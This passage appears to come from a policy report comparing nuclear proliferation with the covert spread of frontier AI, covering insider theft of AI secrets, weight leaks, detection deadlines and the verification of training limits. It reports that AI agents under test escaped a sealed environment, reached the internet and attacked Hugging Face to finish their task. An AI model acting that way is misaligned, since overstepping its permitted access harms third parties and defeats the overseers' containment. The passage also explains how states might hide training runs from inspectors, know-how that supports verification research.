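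Within weeks of starting to copy the files, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded another, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. According to the indictment, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a company document from that November referred to Google's platform of ten thousand chips and continued, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding also applied to a Chinese government-backed programme that recruits technical talent. Google did not know about either company. Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, 22 months after the copying began.

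In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The trade secrets convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than twelve months in prison, calling the theft "systematic" and "brazen". The usual range was zero to six months, and Ding's lawyers had asked for three months at home.

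In October, the United States then imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Ding, according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

It is unclear whether anyone but Ding ever used the files. His lawyer told the jury that "he never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The lawyer had an interest in saying so, but the convictions do not contradict the claim, because a person can steal a trade secret and never profit from it. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former American defence official who follows such cases, told The Wire China that Ding had gone on "a marketing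 spree" in search of investors. Both descriptions could be accurate, because Ding could have advertised his knowledge of Google's system without handing over the documents.

### The insider then and now

Ding's case resembles the beginning of Khan's career more than the end. Both men had ordinary jobs at foreign companies that trusted them, copied designs for large industrial systems, and offered their expertise in their home countries. Both escaped heavy punishment.

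Khan worked for a government that spent years and a great deal of money turning his drawings into a plant, while Ding was still seeking investors for his start-up, Zhisuan. No public evidence suggests that Zhisuan ever built a copy of Google's platform, which would have required many thousands of advanced chips. Ding's case is therefore better evidence that an insider can take AI methods unnoticed than that a recipient can quickly turn them into a frontier model.

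Khan also had more time to use what he stole than an AI insider would have. The centrifuges he copied in the mid-1970s were still worth buying in 1987, and Iran was installing machines of that type twenty years later. Google's 2022 designs were for chips and software that the company was already working to replace. An AI insider has to pass material on within a year or two, or understand it well enough to keep developing it.

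The experts RAND interviewed agreed that insiders are a significant risk to weights as well, though they disagreed about much else. An insider who took weights would not need the kind of network of traders and workshops that Khan later built, because one delivery would supply the complete product. The buyer could also test the model before paying, as Iraq's scientists had hoped to do with Khan's goods.

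### Researchers who change jobs

A researcher can also carry methods to a rival without stealing anything. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A company can forbid departing employees to take documents or disclose trade secrets, but they will still remember which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run stable.

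The foreign help that Kemp found useful to centrifuge programmes came from experienced engineers, not from Khan's drawings. If AI resembles nuclear technology in this respect, experienced people should matter more than files.

Researchers who change jobs also spread methods among companies, and much of this is lawful and good for research. But it depends on people being free to leave. A state that ran a secret AI programme could forbid its researchers to resign or go abroad, as the Soviet Union did with its weapons scientists. This would close a route by which knowledge now reaches rivals within months. The state would have to trust those researchers more, however, because each would know something that other governments would pay for.

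## Whether a covert AI success would spread faster than a first bomb

The nuclear and AI cases differ most in what changed hands. In the table, a "working capability" means a first test for the Soviet Union and Britain, enrichment or bomb material for those who acquired centrifuges, and a usable model in the AI cases.

| Case | What moved | Could the recipient copy it? | What the recipient still lacked | Time to a working capability | Passed on again? |
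|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, 1945 | Fuchs's description of the bomb | Yes | Plutonium, practical skill | Four years | In part, to China |
| Los Alamos to Britain | A manual written from memory, returning scientists | Yes | Plutonium, staff | About five years | None known |
| URENCO to Pakistan, 1975 | Centrifuge drawings, a list of suppliers | Yes | Precision industry, materials | Over two years to enrich any uranium, seven to ten to bomb material | Yes, to at least three countries |
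| China to Pakistan, early 1980s | A warhead design, probably lectures | Yes | Enriched uranium | Unclear | Yes, to Libya |
| Khan network to Iran, from 1987 | Drawings, parts for 500 centrifuges | Drawings only | Good parts, trained staff | 18 to 20 years | None known |
| Pakistan to North Korea, from about 1997 | One or two dozen centrifuges, training | Only by building more | A full plant | At most 13 years | Uranium gas to Libya, very likely |
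| Khan network to Libya, 1997 to 2003 | Centrifuges, parts, a machine shop, weapon documents | Documents only | Rotors, engineers | Never | None known |
| Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3, 2026 | The model's answers | Yes | Little, since Moonshot had chips and a strong model | At most 15 weeks, if the American agencies are right | Yes, as an open-weight model |
| LLaMA leak, 2023 | Model weights | Yes, at almost no cost | Meta's training methods | Almost at once | Yes, to anyone |
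| Google to Linwei Ding, 2022 to 2023 | Designs for AI data centres | Yes | Chips, money, staff | None known | None known |

In every nuclear case here, the recipient got instructions, parts, samples or teaching and still had to produce the bomb material. The people who downloaded LLaMA got a finished model, and Moonshot allegedly got a finished model's answers. Ding took plans, as Khan had, but no one has shown that anything working came from Ding's. The gap between years and weeks is therefore partly due to whether the recipient got plans or the finished product.

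For a capability to spread, a recipient has to learn of it, get a chance to obtain it, receive it and make it work. Iran spent about two years looking for centrifuge technology and another 18 to 20 years getting it to run. Copying a 2-terabyte file of model weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours, and a capable recipient with enough chips might have the model running within days. Transfer and use would almost certainly go faster for a stolen model than they ever did for a bomb. But secrecy could delay the start of this process by years, and nearly all the evidence on AI comes from publicly known models.

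### Why stolen weights would travel fast

Sastry and colleagues make the main argument for speed in an appendix that compares chips with uranium. They argue that nuclear design information is as easy to copy as any other document but has often not been enough for a country to build a bomb, so a bad actor who obtained only scientific information would do little harm to the non-proliferation system. They see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights, which would let someone with moderate expertise in machine learning skip the huge amount of computing that training requires. The same reasoning applies to stolen weights, because a thief would skip the equivalent of running an enrichment plant, whereas Khan's customers skipped only the design of the machines.

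Kemp's work provides part of the evidence for this argument but also complicates it. If Kemp is right that nearly any state can build a basic centrifuge, the bomb spread slowly partly because most governments didn't want it or couldn't manage a long engineering project. Pakistan's seven to ten years would then be a fairer benchmark for a determined and competent rival than Iran's twenty. Running a stolen model would still take much less time than Pakistan needed.

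There is also a record of how quickly early AI models spread. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, collected five examples.

| Original | What followed | Interval | What the followers had |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, Nvidia's generator of realistic faces | Public use, including fake social media accounts | Immediate | The model itself |
| LLaMA, from Meta | Copies on several websites | About a week | The weights |
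| ChatGPT, from OpenAI | Alpaca, from Stanford University | About three months | LLaMA, and answers from an OpenAI model |
| GPT-3, from OpenAI | Gopher, from DeepMind | About seven months | A published description, and DeepMind's own staff and chips |
| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures | OpenFold, from a group of researchers | About two years | A published method |

The intervals are not strictly comparable. The one for StyleGAN starts when Nvidia released the model, two months after describing it, while the others start from announcements. Alpaca was an attempt to recreate ChatGPT for under $600 and did not necessarily match it. Anderljung and colleagues also warn that their examples may not be typical. Even so, people who had the weights could use a capability within days, while those who had to train a model from a description took between seven months and two years.

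In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that others commonly reproduced or improved on a newly announced result within one to two years. They thought the barriers were often low because many leading models used simple techniques and freely available data. Those figures are now out of date, since in May 2026 Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models at about four months.

Gopher was also an early case of a company keeping quiet about a strong model. DeepMind announced it in December 2021, but its model card, a document describing the model, suggests that DeepMind had developed it a year earlier. During that year, the public didn't know that a second company had a model that beat GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. Capabilities can therefore spread faster than announcement dates suggest, and a company can keep a success secret for a year even when it isn't hiding a treaty violation.

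Other writers take it for granted that AI spreads faster. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, calls speed the key difference between AI and nuclear technology, but gives no measurements. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely, while nuclear technology depends on scarce raw materials. But raw uranium was rarely the obstacle in the Khan cases. Libya had enough ore concentrate for nearly 300 weapons and could not process any of it. The essay's other point is that companies make models widely available because they need to earn money from them. This is true of commercial developers, but not of a state hiding a forbidden model.

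### What a copyist loses when the model is secret

The four-month lag and Kimi K3's fifteen weeks both come from a market where rivals can buy access to leading models. If a state keeps a model in a closed building, rivals have no access to it and cannot distil it.

Rivals also learn from an announcement that something can be done. After August 1945, every government knew that an atomic bomb worked and could justify the cost of trying to build one. How much an AI developer needs such a signal depends on the capability. Anderljung and colleagues write that overall performance has tended to improve smoothly as developers added computing power and data, so a rival can expect a larger model to be better without seeing one. But some specific abilities seem to have appeared suddenly as models grew, though researchers dispute this. A rival might not know to look for such an ability if its developer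 kept it secret.

Secrecy also makes it harder for the holder to learn what its model can do. Anderljung and colleagues note that users discovered much of what is known about models' abilities and weaknesses, including that simply asking a model to reason step by step greatly improves its answers. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that some abilities are discovered only after a developer releases a model to a million people. A small team working in secret might have a decisive capability for months before recognising it.

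If most states obeyed an agreement to stop training larger models, a state that broke it could stay ahead for longer than any company does now. Open-weight developers trail the frontier by only a few months because they are racing to catch up, and the agreement would end that race.

Even a perfectly kept secret would lose its value, though, as the cost of reaching a given capability fell. Consider again the imaginary state that trains a model with ten times the permitted 10²⁶ operations. If better methods keep halving the computing needed every eight months, the time until others can train an equally capable model within the limit is

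8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months.

At that point any signatory with enough chips could legally match the forbidden model, unless the parties had lowered the limit. Sastry and colleagues argue more generally that controls on computing may delay the spread of a capability without preventing it. The estimate of 27 months assumes that research continues at its old pace, but an agreement might slow it. A state with too few chips to train or run such a model would still be unable to match it.

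### Why the holder might share it, or refuse

A state that breaks an agreement to gain an advantage loses some of that advantage if it shares the result. But states have given one another a great deal of help with nuclear weapons. In his 2010 book *Exporting the Bomb*, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig studies what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance, which covers weapon designs, bomb material, and help building plants to make that material. He argues that strategic motives explain these transfers better than money does.

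Kroenig argues that a state is more likely to help another get a bomb if it could not easily use military force against the recipient, because it then has little to lose. It is also more likely to help an enemy of its own enemy. The Soviet Union helped China against the United States, France helped Israel when both were hostile to Egypt, and China helped Pakistan against India. Kroenig also argues that a state is less likely to help if it depends on a superpower that objects.

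For AI, this suggests that the states most likely to cheat would keep their models to themselves. Training a forbidden frontier model takes so many chips that few states could do it alone. Those states are powerful, and by Kroenig's reasoning they have the most to lose when weaker countries acquire a capability that could be used against them. A smaller state that had succeeded with stolen methods would be more likely to supply others, as Pakistan did.

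Kroenig treats Pakistan's transfers as acts of state, which fits those to North Korea better than those to Libya. His explanation covers governments that weigh the consequences of a transfer. Khan had his own motives and little reason to protect Pakistan's freedom of action, and an engineer on a secret AI programme could be in the same position.

Suppliers can also change their minds. The Soviet Union agreed in 1957 to give China a sample bomb, broke its promise in 1959, and withdrew its advisers the following year. This delayed China, but it still tested its first bomb in 1964. A government that hands over model weights has no comparable chance to reconsider, because one delivery completes the transfer.

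Civilian help can spread a capability too. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* (2012) finds that countries supplied reactors, materials and training for peaceful use to strengthen allies, befriend their enemies' enemies and sometimes secure oil, and that recipients became more likely to seek nuclear weapons later. Canada, for instance, supplied the research reactor in which India made the plutonium for its 1974 test. Chips and data centres that a government sends to an ally for civilian use could likewise make a later covert AI programme much easier, or give the ally the hardware to run stolen weights.

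Unlike Khan, the holder of an AI model can also let an ally use it over a network while keeping the weights at home. That would provide most of the political benefits of sharing, and the holder could cut off the ally at any time. But the ally could save the model's answers and use them to train its own model, and its officials would know that the original model existed.

### Dominoes that did not fall

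In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states would have nuclear weapons within a decade. Nine have them today. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, and the political scientist Christopher LaRoche recall the prediction in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, republished in Russian by Minval Politika, and describe why many states stopped short of building a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early programmes under intense American pressure, which included security guarantees and threats to end military support. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive, and Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies.

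Nicholas Miller offers a more general explanation in *Nuclear Dominoes*, a 2014 article. He argues that one country's bomb fairly often leads others to want their own, though some scholars had concluded that it seldom does. He also argues that fear of this led the United States to work harder to prevent proliferation, especially after China's test in 1964, and that these efforts helped keep the predicted spread from happening.

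This record is a good reason to doubt forecasts that one AI success would automatically produce a dozen more. But American officials could put pressure on Taiwan only because they knew what it was doing. If nobody knows about an AI success, no one will be frightened into copying it or organise to stop its spread. However, Panda and McKeon (2026) warn in *Trust, but P(verify)* that governments unsure of a rival's capabilities struggle to dismiss worst cases, and that fear of an adversary crossing a key threshold first already shapes much thinking about AI. Even a false rumour of a covert success could therefore lead several states to start forbidden programmes of their own.

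Panda and LaRoche add that the system failed when a government was determined and could withstand pressure, as in India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. The same would probably be true of AI. The states most likely to obtain a secret model soon after its creation are also best able to ignore outside pressure, because they have chips, skilled researchers and capable intelligence services.

### A leader that pulls away

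A follower can catch up only if the leader doesn't improve too fast. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and owning the bomb did little to speed up American research or slow down Soviet research. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* examines how far that monopoly is a useful guide to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. By contrast with the bomb, a covert model that could do AI research might give its owner a growing advantage.

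Suppose two states begin with the same chips and equally good methods, and the efficiency of their methods doubles every eight months. One secretly builds a model that makes its research s times faster. After t months, its advantage in effective compute is

2^((s − 1) × t / 8).

With the fivefold speed-up Banerjee imagined, the leader is 64 times ahead after a year. It has made five years' worth of progress, so the follower would need another four years at its usual pace to reach the same point.

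The answer changes a great deal if part of the research can't go faster. Researchers have to test ideas by running experiments on chips, and a clever model doesn't make the chips run faster. If half of all research time is spent waiting for experiments, and only the other half becomes five times faster, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/5), or about 1.67. After a year the leader is only twice as far along, and the follower is eight months behind. Further improvements may also become harder to find. No public evidence settles which of these cases is closer to the truth.

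Theft would matter more in either case. A rival that stole the model after a year would erase the leader's entire lead in effective compute and gain the same research assistant. Automated research could therefore produce a wider gap than any in nuclear history, but a single theft could close it. This would give the leader more reason to hoard the model and its rivals more reason to spend heavily on stealing it.

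The answer also depends on what counts as a decisive success. AI Frontiers argues that the strategic value of AI is continuous, whereas getting a first nuclear weapon changes a state's position abruptly. A country can still use an older model, but it can't build a bomb with half the uranium it needs. A rival might be only months behind the leader in obtaining a model that is good at finding software flaws, yet years behind in automated research. Estimates of how fast AI spreads therefore need to be specific to a capability, because an estimate that is right for one could be badly wrong for another.

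### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

AI executives and officials have often compared AI with nuclear weapons. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested a counterpart to the agency that regulates American nuclear plants. Panda and LaRoche object that such proposals give the nuclear order too much credit. In their view, cost and pressure from the superpowers often did more than international institutions to restrain states that wanted nuclear weapons, and avoiding nuclear war during the Cold War sometimes depended on luck.

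They also list differences between the two technologies. Inspectors can track and count nuclear material much better than AI components. States built nuclear weapons and still control them closely, while private companies build most AI and move faster than governments can regulate. Nuclear technology has a fairly narrow range of uses, but AI is entering almost every part of the economy. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the essay, stresses that people can copy, transfer and adapt models.

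These objections are strong against regulating ordinary AI companies as if they were enrichment plants. Several are weaker for a covert AI success, because a state that hid a forbidden model would control it closely, have no customers and guard it as a military secret, much as Pakistan guarded Kahuta. The model would still be easy to copy, and that is the difference that matters most once it gets out.

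Rebecca Gibbons draws a similar contrast in War on the Rocks in September 2026, using the term "surety", the American defence department's word for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Governments protect warheads with soldiers and build systems to prevent unauthorised use. AI companies make money by distributing their models quickly and widely, so they don't guard them in the same way. Gibbons concludes that if the models are as dangerous as some experts believe, they deserve the same protection as warheads, but she doubts this is possible while they spread and improve so fast.

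Her main example is the July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a sealed environment, reached the internet and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information they needed for their task. Her account does not mention the agents copying their own weights to another computer, so the incident is not a case of a model spreading. But it does show that a secret model might reveal its existence by breaking into someone else's computers, a risk with no equivalent for a bomb in storage. A government could reduce this risk by disconnecting the model from outside networks, though that would limit how it could use the model.

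Gibbons also points out that a few company heads, with no democratic mandate, can decide to release a model that may later harm millions of people. A secret state programme would involve different people but would concentrate the decision just as much. In the notes to the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. The Khan case supports them, because Pakistan had laws and a military chain of command and still failed to control one of its own laboratories.

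### If the holder keeps the model

Nuclear history provides good evidence that states can keep a decisive capability to themselves. In 1946 the United States stopped sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. South Africa built six warheads in secret, dismantled them as apartheid was ending, and told the world only in 1993. It is not known to have passed a weapon to anyone. But a programme that begins in secret can still spread the technology later. Pakistan's became the source of the Khan network within about a decade.

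The evidence from AI companies is weaker. DeepMind's year of silence about Gopher shows that a developer can keep quiet about a strong model, but DeepMind did not have to fear as much spying as a forbidden state programme would attract. Anthropic limited access to Mythos but announced it publicly. No public case shows how long a government could hide a frontier model while using it.

If the holder keeps the model to itself, others get the capability only by building it themselves. That could take months if rivals are racing, or a couple of years if they are obeying a limit and have to wait while methods slowly improve enough to reach the same capability within it. On those assumptions, a hoarded AI model might stay exclusive for less time than the American bomb did. But if the model speeds up research, its owner will have a better one by the time rivals match it.

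### If it leaks to one rival

The first atomic bomb project was secret, but it leaked to one rival. Fuchs was passing information to the Soviet Union before the first test in July 1945, so Stalin's scientists learned about the weapon before the American public did. Khan's theft from URENCO also benefited only one country at first. Ding's case and the leaked Mistral model show that employees and customers' staff still take valuable files. RAND's experts thought that a capable state could probably overcome the leading companies' defences. Anderljung and colleagues point out that theft is feasible before a developer releases a model, so keeping a model secret from the public does not protect its weights from a spy who already knows where to look.

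The most likely thief of a secret model's weights is a rival state that already has large data centres and experienced AI researchers, and so is quite unlike most of Khan's customers. It might need only days or weeks to start using the model, whereas the Soviet Union took four years to turn Fuchs's description into a bomb. This would be the clearest case of AI spreading faster than the bomb, but the claim is inferred from how models work, since no one has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights.

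A second holder would have the same reasons as the first to keep quiet. The original owner might not know about the theft, and other governments would see no change. The risk of further leaks would rise with each new holder. If each holder had a 5% chance a year of losing the model to someone else, a single holder would have a 23% chance of losing it within five years. With three holders, the chance that at least one would lose it in that time is 54%. The 5% is only an illustration, and careless or divided governments could run a much higher risk.

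### If it becomes public

If the weights of a secret model appeared on the internet, the LLaMA leak and years of open releases suggest that people would almost certainly download them within hours, and the developer could not recall the copies. Most individuals could not afford the chips needed to run the model, but companies, universities, well-funded criminals and nearly all governments could. Nuclear proliferation has never given so many people a working weapon at once.

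The same evidence is much less useful for judging how likely such a release is, because the developers had either shared their models with outsiders or published them on purpose. The holder of a covert model would have no commercial reason to publish it and a strong political reason not to. A release would probably require a disaffected insider, a careless recipient, or a rival that had stolen the weights and wanted to destroy the owner's advantage. For a secret state model, release is probably the least likely of the three outcomes, and also the fastest and hardest to reverse.

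News of the success could also become public without the weights, for example if someone on the programme told a journalist. Other states would then be in roughly the position of every government after August 1945, except that a well-equipped AI developer could start its next training run with chips it already owned.

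## What faster spread would demand of detection

### Timely detection in nuclear safeguards

If a rival could use a stolen AI model within weeks, anyone trying to stop its spread would have to discover the violation much sooner than investigators discovered Khan's sales. Nuclear inspectors already work to a similar deadline. Their objective, under the standard agreement between the IAEA and members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and the deterrence of diversion through the risk of early discovery. Cochran (2005) recounts in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the agreement did not define these terms, and that an advisory group gave them provisional numbers in 1977.

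A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material at which inspectors can no longer rule out a bomb. The IAEA sets it at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. The 440.9 kilograms of 60% uranium that Iran held in June 2025 contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. That fits Grossi's figure of up to ten bombs.

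Whether a discovery is timely depends on how long the state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA estimates that this would take seven to ten days starting from highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks from highly enriched compounds, and three to twelve months from uranium enriched to below 20%. These estimates assume that the state has already built its workshops, tested its methods and finished the rest of the bomb.

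In 2005 the International Atomic Energy Agency aimed to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. Cochran thought the ten-day estimate for turning uranium metal into bomb parts was realistic, since he reckoned that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A state working at that speed could finish before inspectors detected the diversion, even if they met their one-month goal. He also argued that even a month was too short for diplomacy to work, and that ten days would not be enough for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to report to the UN Security Council.

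Inspectors can't measure every container, so they also have to choose how likely they want to be to find a diversion. The IAEA commonly aims for 20%, 50% or 90%. To find how many containers to check, it uses the formula

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)).

Here N is the number of containers, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and D is the number of containers a state would have to take material from to get a significant quantity. If a store holds 100 cylinders and a state would have to empty five, inspectors have to check 37 to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the five. The real chance of discovery is lower if their instruments sometimes fail to recognise an empty cylinder.

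### How much detection deters a violator

The next two calculations use invented numbers for illustration. In both, detection probability means the chance that someone discovers a violation before it succeeds.

Suppose that a state would gain G from a secret success and lose L if others caught it first, both compared with keeping the agreement. If the detection probability is p, the state can expect an average return from cheating of

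(1 − p) × G − p × L.

Cheating stops being worthwhile when this is negative, which happens when

p > G / (G + L).

If the gain equals the loss, the detection probability must exceed 50%. If the gain is nine times the loss, it must exceed 90%.

The rule assumes that the state knows p, cares only about the average outcome, and always succeeds if nobody stops it. A leader who thinks the inspectors are incompetent may cheat whatever the true probability is. The IAEA expects better detection to deter more states, but it calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

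The rule also assumes that governments punish the violations they discover, which the United States was slow to do with Pakistan. If governments act on only half of the violations they find, and otherwise let the violator keep its gain, even inspections that catch every violation bring only a 50% chance of punishment. A state that would gain as much by going unpunished as it would lose if punished would break even on average by cheating, and one with more to gain would come out ahead.

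### How much detection contains the harm

A government might care less about deterring each violator than about how much harm the undetected ones do. Suppose that each undetected success leads on average to k further successes, each as harmful as the first. If one success does harm h, the expected harm from an attempt is

(1 − p) × h × (1 + k).

To keep this the same as it would be with no onward spread, inspectors have to divide their miss rate, 1 − p, by 1 + k. The table starts from a detection probability of 90% and also shows how many of the 100 cylinders in the store inspectors would have to check.

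| Further successes (k) | Acceptable miss rate | Required detection probability | Cylinders to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 37 |
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 46 |
| 9 | 1% | 99% | 61 |

Inspectors can meet the higher standard for declared uranium because they have a list of cylinders and can check more of them, although this is expensive. No such list exists for hidden data centres, so there is no simple way to raise the chance of finding one to 99%.

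The number k covers the whole chain of transfers, including those by later recipients. If each holder passes the capability to r others on average, and r is less than 1, the first success leads to

k = r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r).

Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 raises k from 1 to 9, so a moderate change in how well each holder guards a model can greatly change the total. If r reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the chain continues until no party is left that wants the model and can use it.

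The calculation treats every success as equally harmful, which the Khan cases contradict. Libya never got its purchase to work, while North Korea gained a second and larger source of bomb material. A second holder might reduce some kinds of harm if the danger was that the first would use its monopoly to dominate others. The calculation also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same and that nobody catches the later recipients. If inspectors are good at finding those recipients too, k is smaller than it appears.

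### When deterrence and harm move in opposite directions

Onward spread makes a violation worse for the world, but it may also make the violation less attractive to the violator. Suppose a state would gain nine times as much from a secret model as it would lose if caught, provided nobody else got the model. Deterring this state requires a detection probability above 90%. If there is an even chance that a rival will steal the model, and theft would reduce the gain to three times the loss, the average gain falls to six times the loss. Deterrence then requires a detection probability above 6/7, or about 86%.

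If each undetected success also leads to one more on average, the harm calculation requires a detection probability of 95%. An inspectorate with a probability of 88% would now deter this state, though it couldn't before. But any state that cheated anyway, perhaps because it cared less about exclusivity, would cause twice as much harm on average.

If a violator wanted to pass the model on, faster spread would require better detection both to deter the violator and to limit the harm. A state that expected to sell a model, or to win an ally with it, would count the transfer as part of its gain. Pakistan is suspected of trading centrifuge technology for North Korean missiles, which would have made centrifuges more valuable to it, and Khan's sales to Libya brought his network tens of millions of dollars.

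### The deadline for an AI model

The seizure of the BBC China in 2003 came sixteen years after the Khan network's first documented sale, but still early enough to stop Libya, which had no working plant. A slow trade gives investigators many chances to expose it. If they have a 20% chance each year, they have a 97% chance of succeeding within sixteen years.

An AI training run gives them far less time. The imaginary state that breaks a limit of 10²⁶ operations by training with 10²⁷ might use 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. The run would take

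10²⁷ / (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about nine and a half months. Investigators with a 20% chance of success a year would have only a 16% chance of finding it in that time. For a 90% chance, they would need about a 22% chance every month. If governments then took three months to agree on a response, the investigators would have to succeed in the first six and a half months, which would take a 30% chance every month.

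The deadline can come before the training run ends, because developers save copies of a model while they train it, and a thief or a disloyal engineer could take a nearly finished one. It can also come sooner if the state uses more chips to finish faster, though a larger data centre would be easier to find.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) writes that a system which detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He calls for chips that report on their use during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and graduated penalties.

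Late discovery is also a poor deterrent. If the violator keeps its gain even when caught, cheating is worthwhile unless p × L exceeds G. A state whose gain exceeds its loss would cheat even if it were certain to be caught later. The formula that gave 50% and 90% holds only when discovery also takes away the violator's gain.

After a late discovery, governments could still shut down a data centre running thousands of copies, guard the model against further theft, and look for anyone who had already received it. But a state that promised to delete a model could not prove it had kept no copy. The IAEA had the same problem with Libya's weapon documents.

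Enrichment also leaves better evidence than copying a file does. Since 1995 inspectors have wiped surfaces in centrifuge plants and analysed the particles, which can show what a plant enriched even when the material is long gone. A copied file leaves traces mainly in computer records, which its holder can alter.

### Proposals for checking AI training

States may be unwilling to sign an AI agreement that they can't check, even if they like its rules. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) studies the record of nuclear verification for that reason. Most later proposals would control chips, because a large training run needs so many of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement under which states would halt dangerous advances in AI but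 keep using safe current applications.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare that agreement with seven other proposals. They ask whether an inspectorate could watch the data centres it knows about, keep track of new chips, and find the chips that states have hidden. They think the first two are technically feasible today, and that finding hidden chips will fail first as training a dangerous model takes less computing. Their estimate of what governments could do is optimistic because it leaves out legal and commercial obstacles and disputes over sovereignty.

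At known data centres, inspectors could combine permanent access with tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and monitoring devices built into the chips. They could also rerun part of an operator's declared computation and check that the results match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that power measurements may show whether chips are developing a model or only running one, and that an AI company claiming to spend $1 billion on weather simulation would deserve suspicion. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the chips switched off, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as a reliable last resort because it requires no new technology.

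Inspectors could follow each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre because a few companies dominate the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Governments could stop production at any factory that refused to cooperate. A network of small workshops like the one Khan used could not produce a modern AI chip.

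**Hidden chips.** States would own millions of chips before an agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Epoch used public information and looked only for large sites, so intelligence services could presumably do better. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips or more have no known owner, and a few hundred thousand would be enough for several runs like the imaginary one. If inspectors tracked every new chip, though, they would have to search for the existing ones only once.

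The best way to find a hidden data centre from above is to look for its cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably spot sites that use more than 10 megawatts, about enough for 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The hypothetical training run would use around 100 megawatts. Cochran quotes an estimate that a centrifuge plant able to make material for one bomb a year would need less than 100 kilowatts and about 500 square metres. A secret frontier training run should therefore be easier to find than a small secret enrichment plant.

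That advantage would shrink as training methods improved. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every eight months, after 27 months the state could train an equally good model just as quickly with 10,000 chips, and after four and a half years with 1,000. States could lower the limit to keep such a run illegal, but inspectors would then have to search for sites that look like ordinary buildings.

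A state could also divide a training run among several small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that inspectors may not be able to ignore sites with only hundreds or a few thousand chips. One possible remedy is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data, because large training runs need fast connections, while models in ordinary use can run with slower ones. The paper describes this as feasible with existing technology but with many drawbacks. It estimates that more effective mechanisms would take two years or more to develop.

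Some detection methods depend less on a site's size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points to whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip. The Khan case supports using informers, since sources inside the network led investigators to a ship whose cargo no satellite could have identified.

Even a perfect system for monitoring training would not detect a thief copying a finished model. None of the measures that Koopmanschap and Barten list directly tracks where weights go. Control over chips would still limit a recipient, since a state would have trouble running many copies if inspectors watched all its large data centres. But a secret site with 3,200 chips, enough to run about 10,000 tasks at once, would use only about 4 megawatts, too little for satellites to find it reliably.

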